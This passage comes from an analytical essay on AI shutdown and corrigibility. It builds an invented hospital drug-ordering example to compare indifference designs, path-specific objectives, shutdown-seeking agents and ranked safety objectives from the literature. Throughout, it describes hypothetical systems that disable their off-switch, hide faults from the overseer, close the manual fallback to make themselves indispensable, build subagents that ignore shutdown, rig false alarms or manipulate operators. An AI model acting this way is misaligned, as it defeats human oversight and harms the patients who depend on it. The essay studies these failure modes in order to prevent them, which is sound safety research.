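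The switch still affects whether the system keeps running. Under utility indifference, this doesn't change the system's plans, because it plans as if no shutdown request were coming. Under causal indifference, the switch determines whether the system incurs the penalty in the second imagined world, so the system does better if the switch works.

Causal indifference and utility indifference also differ in how they remove the AI's stake in the request. Causal indifference intervenes on the request, whereas utility indifference conditions on it and so considers only the cases in which no request occurs. The AI can influence which cases those are. Arbital illustrates the danger for a related design that gives the two utility functions fixed weights. In its example, an asteroid is almost certain to hit the Earth, and the AI takes control of the button and commits to pressing it if the asteroid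 strikes. The asteroid misses in every future where nobody has pressed the button, so the AI rates its plan highly and uses the button as what Arbital calls an "outcome pump".

Suppose the hospital system faces an even chance of a warehouse strike that would cut its reward for running from 10 to 4. For a deduction of 1, it can rig a false alarm that leads the overseer to press the button whenever the strike happens. Under utility indifference, ordinary work scores 7, the average of 10 and 4. The false alarm scores 10 − 1 = 9, because the compensation is based on the cases where the overseer does not press, and those are now the cases without a strike. So the system deceives the overseer in order to be switched off, and the compensation covers its loss. Under causal indifference, the false alarm scores 7 − 1 = 6, so the system does not rig it. The original hospital example does not show this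 difference, because the reward there depends only on running and the deduction for each act.

Intervening has its own drawback. In the imagined world where the overseer requests shutdown, the system is faulty three times in ten, the same rate as at a random moment, but at the hospital every real request comes with a fault. A handover routine that works only when the system is sound would therefore succeed in seven of ten imagined shutdowns and in no real ones. Arbital reports a related suspicion, that such an agent might misbehave because it ignores the true correlation between the button and other events.

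### When dependence is a side effect

With the hospital's original costs, both designs choose ordinary work. Now suppose that closing the desk saves the system 1 in staff costs instead of costing it 1, and that removing the switch likewise saves 1 in maintenance. These scores use a penalty of k = 2, and like all the hospital's figures they follow from invented numbers:

| What the system does | Utility indifference, original costs | Causal indifference, original costs | Utility indifference, with savings | Causal indifference, with savings |
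|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work | **10** | **10** | 10 | 10 |
| Removes or disables the switch | 9 | 7.2 | **11** | 9.2 |
| Conceals the fault | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Closes the manual desk | 9 | 9 | **11** | **11** |

A utility-indifferent system may remove the switch or close the desk, since both score 11. Patients then get −1.25 or −1.7, compared with 2.8 under ordinary work. A causally indifferent system keeps the switch, because removing it scores 11 − 0.9k, which is less than 10 for any k above 10/9. But it closes the desk. The overseer of a faulty system faces the same choice between −15 and −20 as before, and leaves the system on.

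The system would close the desk even if the overseer ignored the exit cost, so it isn't doing this in order to stay on. That matters for judging its intentions, but it doesn't help the patients. Carey and Everitt give a formal example with the same structure, in which a system can manipulate its operator, who may then fail to request shutdown when it is needed. Both designs manipulate whenever doing so brings a direct reward, however small. The human then gets −1/4 on average, whereas shutting the system down would have given 0.

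Their positive results assume that this problem does not arise. They prove that each design makes a system shut down when it should, provided that the human still asks for shutdown when it is needed, even though the system is indifferent to the request. Both proofs also assume that shutting down does no harm, which is false for the closed desk.

Even so, indifference improves on the earlier rule, which required the overseer to press the button for every known fault. Under that rule, patients got −3.2 when closing the desk was worthwhile. With an indifferent system, the overseer can choose the lesser harm, and patients get −1.7.

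The penalty k has to exceed the system's gain from damaging the switch divided by the chance that the damage stops a shutdown. If the system could gain 1 by letting the switch fail once in a thousand presses, k would have to be above 1,000. Carey and Everitt's proof chooses a k large enough for every disobedient policy, which is possible because their model has finitely many. But a very large penalty outweighs almost everything else in the system's objective. With k at 1,000, a switch that fails one time in a hundred through ordinary wear lowers the system's expected utility by 10, as much as the system gains by running.

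*Stop button*, an informal online proposal for a design close to causal indifference, predicts this preoccupation. The AI would build an elaborate system to watch for people who want to press the button and would press it for them, in case they trip on the way. The proposal treats this as a tolerable flaw. An AI that watches its overseer so closely would also be well placed to influence them, though causal indifference gives it no reason to.

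### Subagents

The protection for the mechanism channel also depends on what counts as shutdown. In *Stop button*, the AI earns credit in the imagined shutdown if somebody presses the button and the AI itself stops. The proposal describes a scenario in which the AI stops but its drones carry on and kill everyone, which scores high on both parts of the score. A commenter adds that the AI has a positive incentive to build a copy of itself that isn't wired to the button, so that it can press the button and let the copy pursue the original goal.

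Carey and Everitt avoid this by counting subagents in S, so a drug-ordering system with a duplicate on another server receives the full penalty. Utility indifference would compensate the system for that penalty, so it may build subagents that ignore shutdown commands. Causal indifference gives it a reason not to, provided someone can define a subagent precisely enough for the penalty to apply. Closing the desk leaves no subagent behind, so a better definition of subagents wouldn't affect it.

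### Good influence disappears too

An indifferent system also loses its reasons to influence the overseer for the better. For a system that wanted to stay on, paying for the pharmacist's check was as good as closing the desk. An indifferent system scores 9 for the check and 10 for ordinary work, so it doesn't hire a pharmacist. *Stop button* accepts this consequence. The threat of the button no longer motivates the AI to please people, so designers who want it to do so have to write that into its ordinary goal.

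An indifferent system gains nothing by informing the overseer, just as it gains nothing by lying. A system with a stake in staying on would tell a newly appointed overseer that the hospital had already closed the manual desk, but an indifferent one has no incentive to give that warning. Carey and Everitt count this as a shortcoming of causal indifference. Designers could reward accurate reports in R^N, but they would then have to say which facts the overseer needs. A system with a stake in the decision would have looked for those facts itself, though only for the ones in its favour.

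### Path-specific objectives

Causal indifference ignores effects that pass through one variable, the request. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) generalises this to any part of the world that designers don't want the agent to use as a means. It calls such a part delicate if it is subtle, meaning designers would find it hard to write a reward for it, and manipulable, meaning deliberate action on it can easily do harm. Its example is a person's political beliefs. A recommender system may gain by changing them, and designers don't want to specify which beliefs it should encourage instead.

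They list several ways for a variable to be subtle. There may be no ethical ranking of its values, or designers may not trust themselves to describe one. The agent may be able to tamper with whatever enforces the reward. The law may forbid rewarding the outcome, as with moving a market price. Or designers may want to keep roles separate, as when judges apply the law without regard to the political consequences. The overseer's decision about shutdown is subtle in at least the last way, since a system rewarded when the overseer decides a particular way would be doing the overseer's job.

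To calculate a path-specific objective for one decision:

1. Choose a default action, such as ordinary work.
2. Work out the value that the delicate variable would have taken under the default.
3. Score every available action as if the delicate variable had that value, and let everything else respond to the action normally.

This is the nested counterfactual from the ICI test, now used to train the agent. With the exit cost as the delicate variable and ordinary work as the default, closing the desk scores 6, as it did in that test. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent has no ICI on the delicate variable under their objective.

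Which path the designers cut matters a good deal. These are the scores at the hospital with the original costs:

| Effects ignored in scoring | Ordinary work | Disables the switch | Conceals the fault | Closes the desk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 8.7 | 8 | **9** |
| Those through the exit cost | 7 | **8.7** | 8 | 6 |
| Those through the request | 7 | **8.7** | 5 | 6 |
| Those through the request or the switch | **7** | 6 | 5 | 6 |

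Cutting the path through the exit cost closes only the payoff channel, and the system disables the switch. Cutting the path through the request also closes the belief channel, since both channels work by changing the overseer's decision. The system still disables the switch, because it expects the same requests as before and scores higher if they have no effect. Causal indifference avoids this by adding a penalty for running after a request, and a path-specific objective can avoid it by treating the switch as delicate too.

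### What the default leaves out

A path-specific objective keeps the agent from using the delicate variable as a means to its goal, but doesn't require the agent to hold that variable constant. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, an agent is hurrying to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person blocks the short path, and the agent can push them into the river. The long path is worth 1 and the clear short path 10, so an ordinary agent pushes the person in. An agent scored as if the person were still on the path takes the long path. But if the person is already in the river, perhaps because the agent sometimes acts at random and pushed them in by accident, it adapts and takes the short path.

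The hospital's system would adapt in the same way. If the hospital closed the desk last year, the system can count on the overseer to leave it on, and the objective gives it no reason to change that. A problem arises when the system decides many times, because if each day's objective takes the current state of the desk as its default, whatever the system did yesterday, for any reason, becomes part of today's default. Theories of coercion face the same problem with the closed desk.

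Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways of setting the default over several steps. The simplest freezes the delicate variable at its current value. Another uses a rule for how the variable would normally change. They consider the best to be simulating how it would have changed under a trusted policy, but this requires a good simulation. In each case the incentive returns if the default depends on the agent's action, even indirectly.

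### Stability

Removing the AI's incentive to influence the delicate variable makes that variable safe only if the AI is unlikely to damage it without trying to. Farquhar and colleagues call such a variable stable. They compare a variable that is both stable and manipulable to a puzzle box, which opens easily when pressed in the right places but survives being fumbled with, or even used as a mallet.

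They tested what happens without stability in a simulated recommender system with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users became more interested in whatever the system showed them. An ordinary system gradually moved users towards more predictable tastes. A path-specific objective slowed this drift with no meaningful loss of accuracy, and added less than 15% to the training time. But tastes still drifted, as they did even when recommendations were random. Accurate recommendations show a user the same topic repeatedly, which changes the user's tastes whether or not the system has an incentive to change them.

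Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because most people think for themselves and are influenced from many directions. A hospital's fallback faces pressure mostly from one direction, as in the earlier example where the value of shutdown drifted down to −8 through ordinary work alone. No choice of default prevents this drift. If the default is ordinary work, the drift counts as something that would have happened anyway. If the default is having no system, the score is calculated as if the desk were still healthy, while the system's actual work weakens it.

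Cutting the path can even make such damage more likely. Suppose the system cares about patients and can see that the manual desk, which makes shutdown safe, is weakening. It might want the overseer to keep that option in case it has a fault it can't detect itself. But if its objective ignores every effect through the exit cost, strengthening the desk doesn't count, so the system stops maintaining it.

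### Why experiments cannot measure these scores

Designers also have to estimate the effect they want to train on. Experiments can be enough for effects that take a single step. Farquhar and colleagues explain that experiments can't identify effects that take more steps without further assumptions, because the same variable can lie both on a path that counts toward the effect and on one that doesn't.

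The number of trained staff at the hospital could be such a variable. Reassigning staff saves money, which should count towards the system's score, but it also raises the exit cost, which shouldn't count. To score the reassignment, we need to know what the reward would be if the staff were gone when we calculate the budget but still there when we calculate the exit cost. A hospital can run one trial with the staff and another without them, but it can't observe that combination in a single trial.

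A simulator can run the same month twice, once with the staff and once without, using the same random events, and combine the results. Farquhar and colleagues accept simulation as a way round the problem, and think that milder assumptions may sometimes put bounds on the answer. In both cases the designers also need the right graph and some way of observing the delicate variable, which is hard for something like an overseer's beliefs. An error in the simulation makes the score inaccurate but doesn't restore the system's incentive, provided that the default still doesn't depend on what the system does. Designers may therefore be able to use a crude estimate of the default without making the system less safe, though it will do its job less well.

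### Agents that want to be shut down

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose giving an AI a stake in being shut down by making shutdown its only final goal. Its designers make it useful by keeping shutdown out of its reach. For example, they might lock the button in a safe and offer to open it once the AI has completed its tasks. An AI that learns to hack can open the safe and switch itself off, which is less harmful than most uses of hacking. The goal thus acts as a tripwire for dangerous abilities. Goldstein and Robinson also argue that shutdown is easier to specify than human flourishing, since designers could define it as computing power falling below some threshold.

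Soares and colleagues' worry about agents that seek their own shutdown applies to this proposal. In the hospital example, such an agent would use the same channels to get itself stopped. Suppose the system earns 10 if the overseer stops it and 0 if it keeps running. Ordinary work then has an expected payoff of 3, because the overseer stops the system when there is a fault. By giving up 1 unit of payoff, the system can spoil enough orders to make running it worth −5 even when it is sound. An informed overseer then presses the button every time, and the system gets 9. It has used the payoff channel by lowering V_run, the value of running. It could also use the belief channel, by reporting a fault that doesn't exist.

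At a hospital with a manual desk, patients lose little from a press beyond the 2.8 they would have had from ordinary work and whatever harm the spoiled orders did first. Without the desk, shutdown is worth −20, so an overseer won't press for a fault that does only 15 in harm, and the system has to make running worse than −20 to get the overseer to press. The more the hospital depends on such a system, the more harm the system has reason to do. The system would also gain by restoring the desk, since the overseer would then press when there was a fault. That would get the system 3 − 1 = 2, but it still gets 9 by spoiling orders.

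Goldstein and Robinson don't regard manipulation as a decisive objection. If an AI is asked for cute pictures of animals and produces disturbing ones to get itself switched off, its designers switch it off, learn from the episode and build a better environment. The designers could also respond to misbehaviour with a slow shutdown, which leaves the AI running with too little computing power to manipulate anyone. In the hospital example, ordinary work is worth 3 to the system and spoiling the orders takes 1 off its payoff, so a slow shutdown deters sabotage if it is worth less than 4. This works only if the overseer can tell sabotage from a genuine fault. Because a genuine fault still leads to a quick shutdown, the system has a reason to make its sabotage look like one.

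The reply that this kind of failure is safe also assumes that losing the AI would do little harm. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, points out that the loss could be harmful if people have come to depend on a very capable AI before it works out how to shut itself down. To make this less likely, he suggests obstacles that an AI will get past either immediately or never, since people could become dependent on it while it works on a slower obstacle. Going back to an older AI may not help, because if a newly published discovery made the shutdown possible, the older AI may be able to use it too.

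Conitzer's design makes shutdown the primary goal and useful work a secondary one. The AI starts inside a weak sandbox, a restricted computing environment, with an easy shutdown button just outside it. A second and much stronger sandbox surrounds both. Designers set up the inner sandbox so that any worrying ability would let the AI get out. For example, they could create a public website that triggers shutdown when anyone visits it. An AI that gains free access to the internet, or can talk a person into visiting the site for it, could then shut itself down immediately.

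He describes several ways the design could go wrong. The AI might blow up the world to ensure its shutdown, or rearrange the world first so that its plan can't fail. To check that it has really stopped, it might start other AIs, which would keep running after it shut down. It might also help similar AIs shut down, reasoning that if it does, they probably will too. His sketch of a proof that the design prevents dangerous AI relies on four assumptions: designers have anticipated every dangerous ability, they test a weaker AI that can escape the inner sandbox before building a dangerous one, the weaker AI presses the button at once, and people then stop building stronger ones. The AI's goal can't guarantee the last assumption, which depends on people.

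An AI that wants to be stopped has no reason to disable its switch, so the mechanism channel is less of a worry, though other AIs it leaves running would still be a problem. Such an AI isn't fully corrigible, however. Goldstein and Robinson acknowledge that it may resist attempts to remove its shutdown goal, because it would be less likely to shut down without it.

### Agents with no preference between shorter and longer runs

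Thornley proposes giving up the assumption of complete preferences, on which his Second Theorem depends. His agent has preferences between courses of events that last equally long, so it would rather fill more orders than fewer before a given shutdown time, but it has no preference between a shorter run and a longer one. Lacking a preference differs from indifference because an agent indifferent between the two runs would choose the longer one if that run were slightly improved, whereas an agent that lacks a preference need not. To deal with uncertainty, Thornley adds the condition that the agent doesn't choose an option that is worse than another at every length of run.

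With the hospital's original costs, that condition rules out all three channels. Disabling the switch, concealing the fault and closing the desk each leave the system 1 or 2 worse off whether or not the overseer stops it, and the only benefit to the system is a better chance of a longer run. But if closing the desk or removing the switch saves the system 1, the system is better off at every length of run, and the condition no longer rules that action out. The system is then in much the same position as one with utility indifference. It won't accept a loss to avoid shutdown, to repair a broken switch or to keep the manual desk open.

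## Requiring obedience, vigilance and a harmless shutdown

A system with no stake in the overseer's decision may still close the manual desk if that happens to save money. Designers can instead set conditions on the system's actions and their consequences, whatever its reasons for acting. Carey and Everitt give three such conditions and prove that a policy meeting all of them leaves humans no worse off, on average, than at a neutral level.

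The conditions apply to the earlier model, in which H = 0 means a request to shut down, S = 0 means a completed shutdown of the system and its subagents, and U is human utility. A policy is beneficial if E[U] ≥ 0. Carey and Everitt also use U_{S=0}, the utility humans would get if someone stopped the system by hand without undoing anything it had already done. In the hospital example, the average of U_{S=0} is V_stop, the value of shutdown.

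### The three conditions

- **Obedience:** P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. If somebody sets the request to "shut down", the system certainly stops.
- **Vigilance:** the overseer requests shutdown (H = 0) whenever E[U | what they know] < E[U_{S=0} | what they know]. A policy ensures vigilance if the overseer is vigilant with probability 1.
- **Caution:** E[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0. Shutting the system down leaves humans, on average, at or above the neutral level.

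Carey and Everitt call a policy that meets all three shutdown instructable. In the hospital example, each way of staying on breaks exactly one condition:

| What the system does | Obedient | Ensures vigilance | Cautious | Expected payoff to humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work | yes | yes | yes | +2.8 |
| Disables the switch | **no** | yes | yes | −1.25 |
| Conceals the fault | yes | **no** | yes | −1.7 |
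| Closes the manual desk | yes | yes | **no** | −1.7 |

With the switch disabled, a request stops the system only one time in ten. The overseer still presses the button at every fault, and shutdown still does no harm when it happens.

Concealment does not interfere with the switch or the desk. Vigilance depends on the system's actual policy, not on what the overseer believes it to be. If the system always produces clean reports, running it after a clean report is worth −1.7 and stopping it is worth 0, so a vigilant overseer would stop it. An overseer who trusts the report is therefore never vigilant, even in the seven cases in ten where the system is sound.

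Once the desk is closed, an overseer who learns of a fault rightly leaves the system on, because that is worth −15 and shutdown is worth −20. The overseer is vigilant and the system would obey, but a shutdown worth −20 violates caution. The pharmacist's check meets all three conditions, because the desk stays open and shutdown is still worth 0. Caution therefore distinguishes the two projects, although both gave the system the same payoff and led the overseer to the same decision.

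Carey and Everitt stress that shutdown instructability is a property of a system and a particular human together. An overseer who pressed the button at every clean report would be vigilant even with a system that hides its faults, but humans would get 0. If the overseer overlooks one fault in a hundred, patients lose only 0.045 on average, but even the system's ordinary work no longer ensures vigilance. To ensure it, the system would have to repeat the alarm until the overseer reacted. Carey and Everitt accept that the system might even manipulate the overseer into being vigilant, if its other acts made up for the harm.

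### Why the three together are enough

The proof sorts situations by what the overseer knows. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, writes it out as a chain of inequalities, which comes to this:

1. Take the situations in which letting the system carry on would be worse than shutdown. A vigilant overseer requests shutdown and an obedient system stops, so humans get the value of shutdown.
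2. In every other situation, letting the system carry on is worth at least as much as shutdown.
3. Averaged over all situations, humans therefore get at least the average value of shutdown: E[U] ≥ E[U_{S=0}].
4. By caution, E[U_{S=0}] is at least 0, so E[U] is at least 0 as well.

Obedience and vigilance establish only the third step. With the desk closed, that step is −1.7 ≥ −20. This is true but does little to protect the patients, because it only compares running the system with stopping it, and the system has made stopping it very bad.

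The proof works with a weaker form of obedience, in which the system never ignores a request the overseer actually makes, P(S ≠ 0, H = 0) = 0. Suppose the drug-ordering system rewires its switch to work only while the fault alarm is on. This overseer presses only when there is a fault, so every press works and nobody notices the change. But full obedience fails, because a press at any other time would do nothing. Even under favourable assumptions, utility indifference secures only the weaker form.

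### Systems that stop unasked

Instructing a system takes constant supervision, which may be impractical. Carey and Everitt therefore define a second property, shutdown alignment. A policy is shutdown aligned if the system stops whenever stopping is better than carrying on, given what the overseer knows, whether or not anyone asks. Shutdown alignment and caution together also guarantee that the policy is beneficial, and the proof is the same except that its first step is assumed. Every shutdown instructable policy is shutdown aligned.

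The reverse doesn't hold, as their chat bot example shows. Half of the bot's users gain 1 from talking to it and the other half lose 1. Users who aren't manipulated ask it to stop exactly when they dislike it, so a bot that obeys users and doesn't manipulate them is worth 1/2 on average. Another bot could manipulate each user into asking for the opposite of what they want, then do the opposite of what they ask. It would also stop exactly when it should and be worth 1/2. This second bot is shutdown aligned even though it manipulates and disobeys every user.

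Carey and Everitt prove that some systems can be aligned only by keeping the human vigilant and following the human's requests. This holds for a cautious system that doesn't shut down indiscriminately, reliably controls whether it stops, and remains uncertain enough about what the human wants. Such a system needs instructions because it can't work out the human's wishes on its own.

### If the overseer changes their mind

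The two chat bots differ once users' wishes change. If users come to care only about being obeyed, the second bot is worth −1 to them, while shutdown would be worth 0. Alexander Turner proposed in 2020 that the point of corrigibility is to avoid such cases, and called this property non-obstruction. A policy is non-obstructive with respect to a set of possible human values, each paired with the human behaviour that goes with it, if humans do at least as well under each as they would if the system shut down. A commenter, Dennis, suggested that corrigibility might be the only way to achieve this.

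Carey and Everitt's Theorem 14 partly confirms the suggestion. A policy is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive under every change of values and behaviour that preserves vigilance. A change preserves vigilance if an overseer who was vigilant before it is still vigilant after it.

One direction follows from the first three steps of the earlier proof. For the other, Carey and Everitt choose human values under which the failure does great harm. If the system sometimes disobeys, they suppose that humans object very strongly to disobedience. If the overseer sometimes fails to request a needed shutdown, they suppose that each such failure causes an enormous loss. However rare the failure, a large enough loss makes running the system worse than stopping it, which is why the definitions require certainty.

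The theorem doesn't require caution. Suppose the system has closed the manual desk, and the hospital then decides that automated ordering is intolerable and values running the system at −30, whether or not there is a fault. The overseer presses the button, the system stops and patients get −20. That equals the value of shutdown, so the system is non-obstructive by this definition, even though pressing the button before the desk closed would have done patients no harm. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that a non-obstructive agent can still avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable.

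### A system that can afford to close the desk

Caution rules out the closed desk in the original example, but not in general. Suppose the system first corrects years of errors in the hospital's prescription records. This is worth +30 to patients, who keep the benefit if the system stops. It then closes the manual desk. The figures follow from the hospital's invented numbers and don't come from Carey and Everitt:

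| Outcome | Desk open | Desk closed |
|---|---|---|
| Sound system runs | +34 | +34 |
| Faulty system runs | +15 | +15 |
| System shuts down | +30 | +10 |

With the desk closed, the system meets all three conditions. The switch works, so the system is obedient. An overseer who learns of a fault leaves the system on because 15 is more than the 10 from shutdown, so they are vigilant. Shutdown leaves humans at +10, so the system is cautious. Yet nobody switches it off, and patients get 28.3 on average instead of the 32.8 they would get with the desk open, the same loss of 4.5 as before.

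Carey and Everitt's theorem still holds, since 28.3 is well above 0. But caution does not close the payoff channel, because a system can impose any exit cost up to the size of the benefit it has already delivered. At this hospital, an exit cost just over 15 makes the system permanent, so any lasting benefit above 15 is enough.

The benefits of normal operation could also offset the harm of a worse shutdown. Carey and Everitt note that a long-running system can be treated as a series of shutdown problems, where the first decision in each represents everything the system has done up to then. Suppose each month without a fault is worth 4 to patients and no fault can appear in the first four months, so patients have gained 16 by the end of them. If the system then raises the harm from shutdown to 16, shutting it down leaves patients at 0, while a faulty month leaves them at +1. The system therefore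 meets the requirements and stays on.

A stricter reading of caution helps only partly. *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) paraphrases the third condition as saying that shutdown is never harmful, but the formal condition concerns an average. A system that can test itself might leave a lasting benefit of 9 whenever it is sound and close the desk whenever it is faulty. The average value of shutdown is then 0.7 × 9 − 0.3 × 20 = 0.3, so the system is cautious even though shutting it down when it is faulty does 20 units of harm. The stricter wording excludes this system but not the one that corrected the records, because shutting that one down leaves patients at +10 in every case.

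### Where to put zero

Carey and Everitt treat 0 as a neutral level and say that this loses no generality, because any utility function can be shifted until 0 marks the required level. The shift makes no difference to the mathematics, but somebody has to decide what the required level is. One choice is the welfare patients would have had without the system. Another is the welfare that shutdown would leave them with if the system had kept to ordinary work. The two give different verdicts:

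| What has happened | Value of shutdown | Against having no system | Against ordinary work |
|---|---|---|---|
| System closed the desk | −20 | fails (0) | fails (0) |
| Staff slowly forgot how to order by hand | −8 | fails (0) | passes (−8) |
| System added +30, then closed the desk | +10 | passes (0) | fails (+30) |

The number in brackets is the level that shutdown has to reach. Comparing shutdown with ordinary work detects a system whose earlier benefits offset the harm of shutting it down, but misses dependence that ordinary work itself creates. Comparing it with having no system detects that dependence but misses harm offset by earlier benefits.

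Requiring shutdown to reach the higher of the two levels would catch all three cases. But it would forbid some bargains patients might welcome, such as a reorganisation that makes running worth 10 more and leaves them at +28 instead of +30 after a shutdown. The designers would also have to estimate what would have happened in a history that never took place, as they do when they choose the default for a path-specific objective.

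The starting point also matters for inherited dependence. If the hospital closed its desk before it installed the system, shutdown is worth −20 from the first day. If zero is set at a hospital with a working desk, the system can be cautious only if it makes up those 20 units, by reopening the desk or by producing a lasting benefit of that size. If the designers move zero down to −20, the system counts as cautious without doing anything, but the theorem then guarantees only that patients do no worse than in a hospital where nobody can order drugs.

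### Optimising within the conditions

Carey and Everitt turn their definition into an algorithm, constrained optimisation. It chooses the policy with the highest expected reward among those that are obedient and cautious and ensure vigilance. If any policy meets these three conditions, the algorithm returns one that is shutdown instructable.

At the hospital, this leaves the system with ordinary work, which earns it 7, and the pharmacist's check, which earns it 9. It chooses the pharmacist's check, and patients get 3.1. An indifferent system had no reason to pay for the pharmacist and would close the desk to save on staff. The constrained system can't close the desk, however much that would save, because caution depends on the exit cost, whatever the system's reason for raising it.

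But the constrained system still gains by staying on. If no pharmacist is available, closing the desk would earn the system 9 instead of 7. It would therefore give up as much as 2 to produce a lasting benefit of 20, which it needs to close the desk and remain cautious. Patients would gain overall, but they would lose the use of the switch.

The main difficulty is that the algorithm needs the human utility function, U, because vigilance and caution are both defined in terms of it. Carey and Everitt point out that designers who had U could build a system to maximise it, and would have much less need for instructions. People want a shutdown button largely because they expect mistakes in the system's objective, and a method that takes the correct objective as an input doesn't help with those mistakes.

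The three conditions require different amounts of this information. Obedience requires none, though designers do have to say what counts as shutdown. Caution requires only the sign of one average, and people may easily agree that wards without drugs are below any sensible neutral level. Vigilance requires a comparison between running and stopping in every situation the overseer might face. Once past benefits count, errors in valuing them still matter for caution. If designers credit the system with 30 for work that was worth 5, they will calculate that shutdown leaves patients at +10 when it actually leaves them at −15.

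To approximate vigilance without U, Carey and Everitt suggest having AI advisers debate a plan's merits, training the system to explain its plan's consequences, and using interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, to detect lying. They expect some of these methods to fall short because the theorem requires vigilance with probability one.

Testing can't make us certain of obedience either, because a system may behave differently once it leaves the test environment. Gunter and colleagues prove that shutdown carries over to a new environment under limited conditions. Suppose every policy within ε of optimal stops within N steps on average in one environment. Then in a sufficiently similar environment, every policy within ε/2 of optimal stops within N + 1, provided it doesn't "play dead". A system plays dead when it enters a state that closely resembles shutdown but that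 it can leave. Their notion of shutdown also requires less than obedience, since a system may resist for a while, or influence the decision to stop it, as long as it stops later.

To achieve caution, Carey and Everitt suggest impact measures, which don't require the precise human utility function and favour acts with small or reversible effects. One of them, attainable utility preservation, gives the system a list of auxiliary goals and penalises acts that change how well it could achieve them. If one of those goals is to keep the wards supplied while the system is off, closing the desk is penalised even when it is only a side effect of saving money. Carey uses the term "impact incentive" for this broader kind of influence, which includes both means and side effects. If none of the auxiliary goals depends on the desk, the measure doesn't penalise closing it. A measure that penalises every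 large change may also discourage the system from correcting the prescription records.

### Ranked objectives

Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, avoids putting the human utility function into the safety conditions. The system has five objectives, weighted so heavily in order of importance that no gain on the task can make up for a loss on safety. The setting is a version of the off-switch game in which the human and the assistant each see only part of the situation, and the assistant can also send messages. Each of the four safety terms corresponds roughly to one channel, and the first two cover the same one:

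| Rank | Objective | How the system scores | Channel covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deference | +1 for waiting for approval, −1 for acting without it or switching itself off | mechanism |
| 2 | Switch access | Loses points for any change in the chance that the switch works, compared with doing nothing | mechanism |
| 3 | Truthfulness | +1 if everything it says is true, otherwise −1 | belief |
| 4 | Low impact | Loses points for the average change across a list of auxiliary goals, compared with doing nothing | payoff |
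| 5 | Task | Ordinary reward, between −B and B | none |

The ranking works because the task reward is bounded. The weights are α₁ to α₅, and one of Nayebi's conditions is α₄ > (2B/|c|) · α₅, where c is the low-impact score that an unwanted act incurs. The system can gain at most 2B on the task, and the condition makes the weighted loss on low impact larger than the weighted gain. If B is 20, there are ten auxiliary goals and closing the desk ruins one of them completely, then c is −0.1, and low impact must weigh more than 400 times as much as the task. With a hundred goals the ratio must exceed 4,000, so designers who lengthen the list to catch more kinds of harm also have to raise the weight on low impact.

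Nayebi proves that, with suitable weights on the objectives, every optimal policy waits for approval, leaves the switch unchanged, tells the truth and keeps its impact penalty at zero. This holds whatever the human and the assistant each know, and however imperfect the human's decisions are. By contrast, an assistance agent may bypass an overseer who makes mistakes. When designers have to learn the objectives from data, the bound on the probability of a violation rises in proportion to the errors and falls as the gaps between the weights widen.

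Deference also gives some protection against the payoff channel, because the system has to propose closing the desk before it does so. A vigilant overseer who understands the proposal will shut the system down while the desk is still open, since 0 is better than −1.7. The protection is weaker if the proposal reads "reassign two clerks" and the overseer doesn't realise that these are the last two people who can order by hand.

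The truthfulness term covers only part of the belief channel, because the system gets its full score if every statement it makes is true, even if it says nothing about a fault. Nayebi relies on the low-impact term to block true statements that mislead people towards irreversible outcomes. The switch-access term penalises any change in the chance that the switch works, so a system would lose points for repairing a broken switch, whereas Soares and colleagues want a corrigible system to repair its safety measures.

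The ranking alone also does not guarantee that humans benefit. Nayebi shows that a corrigible policy can do harm on average and that a beneficial policy can resist correction. To guarantee benefit, he assumes that the overseer is vigilant and that caution holds, then applies Carey and Everitt's theorem.

His version of caution concerns the value of shutting down immediately, before the assistant has done anything. The hospital meets this condition on the first day, when the desk is open, and nothing the system does later can change that. Once the system can act over many rounds, only the low-impact penalty and the overseer's approval keep it from interfering with the desk. The multi-round guarantee is informative only if the system's worst expected task utility is at least B, the most a single round can yield, which is a demanding requirement.

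### Penalties, loopholes and what safety costs

Soares and colleagues object to penalties because the agent will look for harmful acts that the definition of a violation misses. The objection also applies to constraints and rankings. A large weight makes a violation not worth committing, but it doesn't broaden the definition. The system that corrects the records and then closes the desk still counts as cautious, and the one that keeps quiet about a fault still counts as truthful. Both still have something to gain from the overseer's decision, so both have a reason to find such gaps.

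Thorstad questions whether the agent would look for gaps at all. His argument about agents that care about human preferences applies most directly once somebody has made a request, and the system closes the desk long before that. But an agent that cares about patients has a reason to leave the desk open even if nobody ever mentions shutdown, because closing it leaves patients 4.5 worse off on average.

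Suppose the system adds w times the patients' expected payoff to its own. Ordinary work then scores 7 + 2.8w and closing the desk scores 9 − 1.7w. If w is above 0.44, the system prefers ordinary work to closing the desk, and also to disabling the switch or concealing the fault. Moderate concern for patients therefore removes the incentive to use any of the three channels, without designers having to define them.

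The more the system gains by running, the more concern it needs. If running were worth 100 to it instead of 10, w would have to exceed 6.4. The system also has to judge patients' welfare correctly, which brings back the main difficulty with constrained optimisation. Concern for people fails when it is too weak or the system misjudges what is good for them, much as penalties fail when the designers' definition is too narrow.

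Thorstad asks whether it is hard to design competent agents that will stop, and won't prevent people from asking them to stop, when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. He grants that agents won't always do what people want, but argues that this is far from causing a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. His claim is narrower than a defence of trusting the drug-ordering system, because an agent could meet his standard and still close a desk to save a little money.

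He also argues that designs against shutdown resistance can reduce an agent's performance. His example is a training method by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, based on Thornley's idea that an agent should have no preference between shorter and longer runs. In a simple grid game, the agent collects coins and can press a button that postpones the end. Cullen and colleagues reward it for choosing at random between a short and a long game, and for collecting as many coins as possible in either. An ordinary agent usually presses the button and collects more coins.

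The loss has no upper limit. If the short game held 1 coin and the long one 100, the trained agent would average about 50 coins and the ordinary one 100. Thorstad compares the trained agent to someone who reasons that, whether or not they go to jail, they will be richer if they don't pay their taxes. That person ignores how paying affects their chance of going to jail, just as the agent ignores its own effect on how long the game lasts. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness does not count this loss.

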